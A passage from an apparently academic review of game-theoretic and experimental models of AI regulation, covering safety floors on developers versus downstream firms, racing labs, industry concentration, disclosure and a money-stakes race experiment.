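Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost more than it earned. It adds the same amount, (1 − *δ*)*R*/2*c*₁, however much the developer has added. If the developer does less safety work, the specialist doesn't make up the difference, so the finished product is less safe and the developer loses revenue.

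A floor on the specialist changes this, because the specialist must now reach the floor from wherever the developer stopped, and will do so as long as the product stays profitable. The developer can save money by doing less and leave the specialist to close the gap. Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who can then relax their own checks.

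### A worked example

If *R*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is *y*/2 − *x*² and the specialist's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now put a floor on the specialist alone. If the developer stops investing in safety, it saves 0.0625, but the product's safety falls from 0.5 to the floor and the developer loses half of the resulting drop in revenue. Stopping pays if (0.5 − floor)/2 is less than 0.0625, which is true of any floor above 0.375. There are four possible outcomes:

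- A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save.
- A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor. The developer contributes nothing and the specialist does the minimum. Just above 0.375, the product loses a quarter of its safety.
- A floor between 0.5 and 2 makes the product safer than it would have been without regulation.
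- A floor above 2 leaves no way for both firms to cover their costs, so there is no product.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's contribution | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
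| none | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a floor of 0.4, the specialist does 60 percent more safety work than before, but the product is 20 percent less safe, so an inspector who checked only the specialist would wrongly conclude that the law was working.

The harmful floors require nothing that the finished product didn't already have. They are both futile and perverse, a combination Hirschman thought was difficult, because a floor that is redundant for the product still guarantees the developer that somebody else will do the work.

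A strict floor on the specialist alone does raise safety, so the example is not an argument against downstream rules in general. The drawback of a floor of 1 is that the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit.

The size of the backfire depends on how the firms split the revenue. If the developer receives a fifth of it, the harmful range starts at 0.45 and safety can fall by at most 10 percent. If it receives four fifths, the range starts at about 0.30 and safety can fall by nearly 40 percent. A developer with a large share does most of the safety work in an unregulated market, so it can cut back more.

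### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety floor on the specialist alone can make the product less safe in the full model, where both firms invest in performance as well as safety. Suppose a firm that adds *P* units of performance and *S* units of safety pays *aP*² + 2*mPS* + *bS*². Working on both together costs less than working on them separately if *m* is negative, and more if *m* is positive. Let *v* be the revenue from a unit of safety divided by the revenue from a unit of performance. A floor that lowers safety always exists, slightly below the unregulated level of safety, if both firms receive some of the revenue and *m* is less than √(*ab*), *av* and *b*/*v* at both firms.

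The condition is that both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. If they would have invested nothing in safety, a safety floor could not reduce that investment.

The theorem fits ordinary product safety better than catastrophic risk, because firms in the model invest in safety only for the revenue it brings in. A hospital will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay much to stop a stranger from using the same software to make a weapon. Where the market rewards safety only slightly, firms invest little in it, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment by much.

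The theorem also establishes only that a harmful floor exists, not how wide the harmful range is or how far safety falls. Laufer and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They do show by simulation that bargaining between the firms doesn't always prevent the harm. In nearly 50,000 games, they varied the floors and the revenue split, and let the firms agree on a split after learning the rule but before investing. Some floors backfired whether the split maximised the firms' total profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller of the two profits.

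In the model, a floor on the developer alone never backfires, but floors on both firms can if the developer's is too low. In the worked example, floors of 0.1 on the developer and 0.45 on the specialist lead the developer to cut its contribution from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product's safety ends up at 0.45. The backfire disappears only when the developer's floor is at least 0.25, the amount it would have contributed anyway.

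The proofs assume quadratic costs, one developer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues say that competition among developers or among specialists could change the result, though they don't know by how much. A specialist that can choose among developers might refuse to buy from one that has cut its safety work, which would make backfiring less likely.

Having several specialists can also worsen the problem. Suppose the numbers are the same, but one developer supplies three industries and receives half the revenue from each. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.75, each specialist adds 0.25, and all three products reach 1. If a regulator sets a floor of 1.2 for one industry, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.5 because it can rely on that industry's specialist to fill a larger gap. The regulated product rises to 1.2, but the other two fall to 0.75. Even a strict floor can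 therefore lower safety in industries it doesn't cover. A law for a single sector, such as medical AI, might have the same effect on everyone else who uses the underlying model.

The model also counts a unit of safety the same whichever firm provides it. But Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East's article that a specialist can't easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the developer's AI model. If the specialist satisfies the regulator with extra checks that miss those flaws, the product could be more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

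Laufer also says that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. Applying it to one would require knowing how safe the products would have been without the law, because that determines whether a floor is weak. The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose developers and companies that build applications, so it doesn't apply to specialists alone. It could still resemble the example with two weak floors if it requires less of developers than they would do anyway.

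### Rules that both firms would want

In the last row of the table, the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, which makes it twice as safe as without regulation. Each firm earns 0.5 and spends 0.25, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Both firms do better this way, but they need a law to make them do it. Neither can trust the other to keep a deal, because each would gain by doing less than it promised. Suppose the developer voluntarily raised its contribution to 0.5. The specialist would then add only its usual 0.25, and the product would reach 0.75. The specialist's profit would rise to 0.3125, while the developer's would fall to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra investment.

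Regulation can serve here as a commitment device, which makes a promise credible by removing the option to break it. The developer can invest more because the law obliges the specialist to do the same. Laufer and colleagues observe that both firms would be willing to pay for such a rule, as long as it cost less than they gained from it.

They prove that this result holds beyond the one example. Suppose a regulator starts from the safety levels that the firms would choose without regulation, then requires a slightly higher level from the developer and raises the level required of the finished product by twice as much. Safety and both firms' profits increase, provided that *m* is neither too positive nor too negative. If safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward firms enough for working on both, so higher minimums would still make the product safer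 but might not raise the firms' profits.

AI companies may ask for regulation in order to form a cartel, as Sacks suspects, but a company can also profit from a rule because it makes its business partners more reliable. Knowing that a company would gain therefore isn't enough to tell the two motives apart. It would help to know whom the company wants the rules to bind. A developer that asks for strict rules on its customers and light ones on itself is asking for the arrangement in the table that earns it the most.

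### Over-regulation in a race

The developer and the specialist are partners who each want the other's work to be good, an interest that rivals in a race don't share. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race to dominate a field of AI, asking when such a race needs regulation and when regulation would do harm.

In the basic version, two teams must complete a series of development steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they tie. A safe team has an extra cost at every step and works at a speed of 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and works at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. It may also get caught at any step, and then it earns nothing for that step.

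The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns the most, and occasionally try something else at random, rather than calculate their best move. Here the players are 100 simulated teams. Some always work safely, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The simulation shows which behaviour becomes common in the long run.

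When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way, and two simple comparisons describe the outcome. The first is between a world where everyone is safe and one where nobody is. Unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The teams are better off if all of them are safe when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

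The second comparison determines which behaviour spreads when a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Safe behaviour spreads when ½ is greater than 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*), or

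*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the borders are at setback risks of about 0.33 and 0.78. They create three zones:

| Setback risk | Name of zone | Better for the teams as a whole | Behaviour that spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.33 | innovation | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | dilemma | safe | unsafe |
| above 0.78 | compliance | safe | safe |

Regulation is useful in the dilemma zone, where teams cut corners although all of them would do better if nobody did. In the compliance zone it has no effect, because the risk is high enough to make teams careful without it. In the innovation zone it reduces welfare, which Han and colleagues measure as the average payoff of the teams. With a setback risk of 10 percent, for instance, unsafe teams can expect 1.35 times as much as safe ones (0.9 × 1.5). A rule that made them all work safely would reduce their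 expected gains by about a quarter.

The rule in that example removes the 10 percent risk of a setback, but it leaves the teams worse off because they reach the prize more slowly. Critics of regulation can use the model to argue that the benefits lost to safety rules may outweigh the reduction in risk, but not that such rules make AI more dangerous.

Even the conclusion about welfare depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues found the same zones when a setback also harmed the other teams in the race, but their measure of welfare leaves out people who aren't racing. A 10 percent chance of disaster might be a good bet for a company that could win an enormous prize but a terrible one for everyone else. If welfare included harm to the public, the innovation zone would shrink, and for a large enough disaster it would almost disappear.

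The compliance zone may also be too reassuring. Teams in the simulation become careful because teams that take large risks earn less, so others stop copying them. This kind of learning requires many races and survivors. Teams could learn this way from faulty products, but not from a disaster that ended the race for everyone.

In a long race, where the prize is very far away, the steady benefits of each step outweigh the prize. Safe and conditionally safe teams then do well at levels of risk where unsafe teams would dominate a short race. In some long races, teams are more cautious than is good for their average payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage these teams to take risks, which would again increase benefits but not safety.

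### Pledges with penalties

A regulator who knew the risk and speed of every project could limit punishment to unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Early in a technology's development nobody has that information, and by the time regulators have it, the technology may be too widespread to control. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that would work without that information.

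They first tested a penalty for all unsafe work, whatever the risk. The penalty slows a team that cuts corners, and if a rival imposes it, it may slow the rival too. When it slows the punished team a lot and the punisher little, safe behaviour becomes common across much of the innovation zone, where the teams would earn more by taking risks. When it is less effective, teams in much of the dilemma zone still behave unsafely. The same penalty can therefore be too harsh for one project and too weak for another.

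The proposed remedy is to let teams choose whether the rule applies to them. Before a race, the two teams can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that agrees and then cuts corners faces punishment from the other team or from an outside institution such as the European Union. A team that openly declines can work unsafely without penalty.

A team that declines to commit can't get ahead by exploiting the caution of teams that are willing to, because those teams work safely only with others that also commit and cut corners too when a rival refuses. This is again a commitment device, but here the firms decide whether to use it.

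In the simulations, the behaviour that was best for the teams became common in each zone:

- At low risk, most teams declined to commit and worked unsafely.
- At intermediate risk, the most successful teams made the agreement, kept it and punished those that broke it.
- At high risk, most teams worked safely without needing an agreement.

An outside institution produced much the same results as punishment by partners.

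Teams can choose whether to join the scheme, but once two teams have signed, they are under a binding obligation with a penalty. Ordinary corporate pledges and the White House accord have no such obligation. The simulations suggest that this difference matters, because some teams made the agreement and then cheated when punishment also hurt the team imposing it.

Like the earlier model, the remedy also uses a narrow view of welfare. It leaves teams free to take risks that benefit the racers as a group, even if the public bears most of the harm. Someone who worries about lost innovation may count that as a success, but a government trying to prevent a catastrophe would need a way to bind the teams that decline to take part.

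## Models of racing, concentration and secrecy

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, every developer faced the same penalties, but real rules are less uniform. A licensing law may reduce the number of developers in the race, a national law may bind one developer but not its rivals, and a ban may push work into secrecy. Theorists have modelled each of these effects, and their models give conflicting results for several of them.

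### Winning by cutting corners

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

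A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* improves its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *s* is the team's safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/*en*. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

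Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A rule that removed competitors would usually lower the risk, but it can raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is more likely to win when it has fewer rivals. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 4.0 to 4.7 percent.

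The report doesn't examine a rule that binds only one team, but its model implies what would happen. Without a rule, if two teams know each other's capabilities and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because then even a rival that takes no precautions can't overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

Suppose a law requires only the leader to reach a safety level of 0.5. The rival can win with any safety level below 0.2, so the risk rises to about 80 percent. If the law requires complete safety, the rival can win with a level just below 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30 percent.

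| Rule | Risk with a lead of 0.3 | Risk with a lead of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 70% | 20% |
| leader must reach 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| leader must reach 1 | 30% | 80% |
| both must reach 0.5 | 20% | 0% |

A safety requirement on the leader alone backfires if the required level is more than the lead but less than twice the lead. The leader then loses the race to a rival that is less careful than the leader would have been. A developer far ahead of its rivals is already careful, so the danger is greatest when the law holds that developer back. Critics make this claim about restraining only careful developers, and it also explains the appeal of the surgical pause, in which a leader slows down only enough to use up its lead. A requirement on both teams doesn't backfire this way, because the leader adds its lead to whatever safety level the rival must reach.

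### Fewer developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give another reason to prefer a concentrated industry. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Mergers, or a licensing rule that also reduced the number of firms, would move resources back to safety.

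In the model, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI as long as there are fewer than a critical number of them. When there are more, they can expect AGI to leave them worse off, but they keep racing. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

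Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can spend some of them on precautions. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous if the industry was already concentrated. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

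*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger and more likely to win a prize, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer is safest, and two developers are the worst case. With more than two, developers become less reckless, as long as winning is worth no more to a developer than avoiding the catastrophe.

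In Polborn's model, adding developers can lower the risk of catastrophe, because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to win the contest when there are many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others share it. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and even a small advantage counts heavily in the contest, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five. These figures describe the safest stable outcome. Complete recklessness is always stable too, because no developer gains by holding back when all the others are reckless.

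A licensing law that reduced the industry from five developers to two would thus lower the risk in the later model and raise it in the earlier one. In the later model, newcomers take resources from a fixed pool, and developers competing for speed use up what would have gone to safety. In the earlier one, restraint uses no resources and each newcomer brings its own technology. Whether licensing would reduce the risk depends partly on how many developers are left and on whether those excluded had been competing with them for the same chips and researchers.

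Competition also affects when firms release AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their systems are technologically similar. But some firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experience, so too few enter the market. A rule that removed competitors would help with early deployment but not with a shortage of entrants.

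All these race models treat safety mainly as something that slows a developer down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. But it finds signs that catastrophic risks are neglected. Concentration could therefore make everyday AI products less reliable even if it made a catastrophe less likely.

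The case for consolidation also leaves out the danger of concentrated power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer firms means a lower risk of doom, but the model doesn't include what the remaining firms might do with their position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites warnings that a company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control.

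That omission could reverse the result. In the table above, when capabilities are public, going from three teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 53 to 42 percent. If the change also raised the risk of an equally bad tyranny by more than about 11 percentage points, total risk would go up. A monopoly is the hardest case because having no rivals removes both the pressure to race and a check on the developer's power.

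### When only one lab slows down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between one lab's restraint and a rule for all labs. The paper models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

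In one model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' combined payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

To explain the gap, Gan asks how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is *r*, the rate at which the labs discount future income, which is 0.25 percent a month. For a racing lab it is

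*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. This comes to about 8.3 percent a month, or 33 times as much. The first term is larger than *r* because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates. It contributes 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize contributes the other 7.5.

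The formula also shows why Gan finds that more labs make the race more dangerous. The risk of catastrophe would be 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four.

These numbers rest on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the 18 months is an input to the calculation, not a finding. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets *κ* to produce that result.

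The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25 percent risk, the rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the risk were below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* would lead labs to choose the assumed research share. The 69-month takeoff requires labs to stop almost all capability research. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent risk.

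One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would, but its restraint doesn't backfire. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

With other inputs, rivals could respond by speeding up. If one lab is restrained slightly, they do so when the prize is worth less than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, where *N* is the number of labs. The threshold is 3 for three labs, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's main case, and 15 for five labs. Total risk would rise only if the rivals' extra speed outweighed the restrained lab's slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, competitors should slow down too if one firm convincingly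 commits to a slower and safer course.

The models differ partly because they calculate overall risk differently. Gan averages risk over the labs, so slowing any one of them directly removes some of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk depends only on the winner's precautions, and a rule can do harm by changing who wins. In Polborn's model, risk depends only on the least restrained developer, so a law that held back the others would not directly reduce it. A critic who expects a national law to backfire is in effect assuming that the danger comes from whoever wins the race. This assumption is more plausible for an AI that escapes control at a new level of capability than for everyday misuse, which can come from any widely used model.

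### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, whose audits leave companies free to develop as fast as they like. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because an audited lab still gains as much from arriving a month earlier and still counts only its own share of the added danger.

Audits could still reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab used 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all that remains, because greater safety makes a further month of delay less valuable. The same safety effort combined with a common speed limit would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

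When Gan instead models more productive safety research, developers race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. This resembles the safety-floor model, in which a developer does less because someone else will do more. In Gan's model the offset is only partial, so the audits still help.

The result depends on what an auditor can do. An auditor with the power to hold back an unsafe AI system would in effect limit how fast labs could move, and the model doesn't cover that case. Writing the accord's checks into law would make them compulsory, but each lab could still set its own pace unless the law also gave auditors that power.

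Full publication would also slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together. A lab would therefore bear the full danger that its work added. Gan shows that the labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule.

Real publication falls short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and it may withhold some of its research. The model also excludes foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. Still, the result suggests that a rule that led labs to stop publishing would make a head start more valuable, in addition to leaving the public less informed.

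### When fear of disaster sustains restraint

A danger that threatens everyone doesn't necessarily make people careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to AGI. In the model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, and both race because they fear coming second.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a less bleak conclusion by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed *g*. The firms can move faster than that, up to a speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

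"Pacing" means keeping level with the threshold, and "racing" means going at full speed. In the simplest case the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant, *λ*. What the firms do when they start level then depends on its size:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. Either firm would do better by racing.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable. A firm will pace if it expects its rival to do so, but one that slows down beside a committed racer loses ground and gains only a brief period of safety.
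- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by pausing for a while.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two borders are 0.5 and 1.

Greater danger makes restraint easier, so a safety measure that reduces the danger can backfire. Suppose the two firms are pacing with *λ* at 0.6, so neither runs any risk. A regulator then introduces emergency measures that reduce *λ* to 0.4. Pacing is no longer stable, and if the firms race forever, a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the regulator also raised *g* to 0.7, the lower border would fall to 0.3 and pacing would remain stable.

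This example assumes that firms know the risk, respond only to profit, and were pacing to begin with. If they were already racing, a measure that reduced the danger would only delay the disaster.

### Hidden progress

The firms in that example see each other's progress immediately, but real AI companies test and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. This lets a firm race in secret and build up a lead before its rival can respond. A longer delay increases both the lead and the temptation to race.

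The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger. Below the lower border, firms race even if they can see everything. At or above the upper border, they can sustain pacing no matter how long the delay is. Between the two borders, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the values used above and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long when *λ* is 0.9 as when *λ* is 0.6.

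A rule that made companies more secretive about their internal models could end restraint in this intermediate range, while a duty to reveal them could make restraint possible. One way to shorten the delay, which Fudenberg and Koh mention, is to have evaluators work inside AI companies, as Amodei has proposed.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops continues to profit from what it has built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond the point after which a firm whose rival has stopped would find further progress not worth the risk. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to notice and do the same.

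When it takes time to detect that a firm has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while its rival keeps racing and adding to the danger. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this requires an average delay more than 15 times as long as a race would typically last before ending in disaster.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and that detection takes on average twice as long as the typical time to disaster. The firms can then stop together only if each sees at least a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Below that level, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Above about 17 percent, a firm may find it worthwhile to stop first.

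These percentages are low because, in the example, safety is worth far more than winning. But they show how a ban could do harm by making developers suspect one another. If a law-abiding developer came to believe that its hidden rivals would almost certainly carry on, it would no longer have a reason to stop.

### Why knowing more can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy makes the race safer in their model. In their table, making capabilities public raises the risk for two teams from zero to 42 percent. Teams cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are closely matched, which they can't learn if they know nothing about anyone's capabilities.

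The models differ in what competitors learn about each other. In the Oxford model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other's choices. In the 2026 papers, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, either by matching their restraint or by racing if they find a rival secretly speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh observe that questions of observation and coordination over time don't arise in a model where everyone chooses once.

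Neither side claims that its result always holds. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder. They also find that when teams have little enmity and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can prevent restraint. In their example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if detection takes on average more than about 2.3 times the typical time to disaster. If detection is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 times the typical time to disaster.

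On these models, the safest disclosure law would show whether developers were keeping to a limit without showing how close the race was. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a lab had paused but keep its test scores confidential. Rivals could still learn something about the lab's position from the fact that it had reached the limit. If a project were driven underground, its rivals would not know how strong it was. That might keep them calm in a race where everyone chooses once, but they also couldn't tell if the project stopped.

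## Experiments and expert judgement

Every model of an AI race makes assumptions about how developers respond to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people playing an AI race game for money. The game is a version of the race that Han and colleagues had earlier simulated.

### A race for a £2 prize

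Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

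Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to influence how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10 percent version because an updated model predicted clearer differences at low risk.

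| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa | Dates of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% | November 2024 to July 2025 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% | June to July 2024 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% | August to October 2024 |

The table covers the 338 participants in the main regressions, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. People played unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the three groups played at different times and came from different countries. The difference is no longer significant in the main regressions, which adjust for nationality and allow for the link between partners.

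People may have taken so many risks when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent because only a player who never played safe faced the full 90 percent. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who does the same ties and earns about £1.18. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect to earn about £1.99.

The clearest pattern, which came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned, was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In a simple version of the main regression, a participant with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, that chance rises only to about 57 percent, and the effect just misses statistical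 significance (p = 0.057). This type allows for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, which reduces the risk of mistaking two reckless players for one reacting to the other.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048). The estimates point the other way after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. Many participants also started with an unsafe move and then reacted to their rival, a combination that earlier race models had often left out.

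A game with a £2 prize can't show what a company would do with billions at stake and lawyers, investors and a reputation to consider. But the game suggests that a race can lead to many unsafe choices, even among people who are not especially inclined to take risks.

### A rule for only one player

The game had no regulator, so it didn't test regulation. It also couldn't have shown a backfire, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

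The results still suggest how rules that bind only one competitor might affect the other. If one player had to choose safe in every round, the other would never see an unsafe move to copy. People who react to their rivals would then play more safely, much as rivals slow down somewhat in Gan's main case when one lab holds back. But the free player could also exploit the rule, because the bound player couldn't respond to an unsafe choice with another, as a rival might in the actual game.

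If the maximum risk in the game were 60 or 90 percent, a player who knew that the rival had to play safe would do best to make exactly one unsafe choice in a nine-round race. That choice would win the prize at a risk of 7 or 10 percent, respectively. The rule would therefore decide who won, but it would give the winner little reason to be reckless. This result depends on a half-step lead being enough to win. A company that needed a large lead would have reason to cut more corners.

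A company slowed down by a rule on some of its work might also take more risks in the work the rule doesn't cover, if people do take more risks when they fall behind. The game provides little evidence for this.

A direct test of the backfire argument would compare races with no rule, a rule for one player and a rule for both. In these races, setbacks would harm bystanders and players could hide unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. Language models could play thousands of such races cheaply, but their choices would be weak evidence of what company managers would do.

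### Managers who read about AI law

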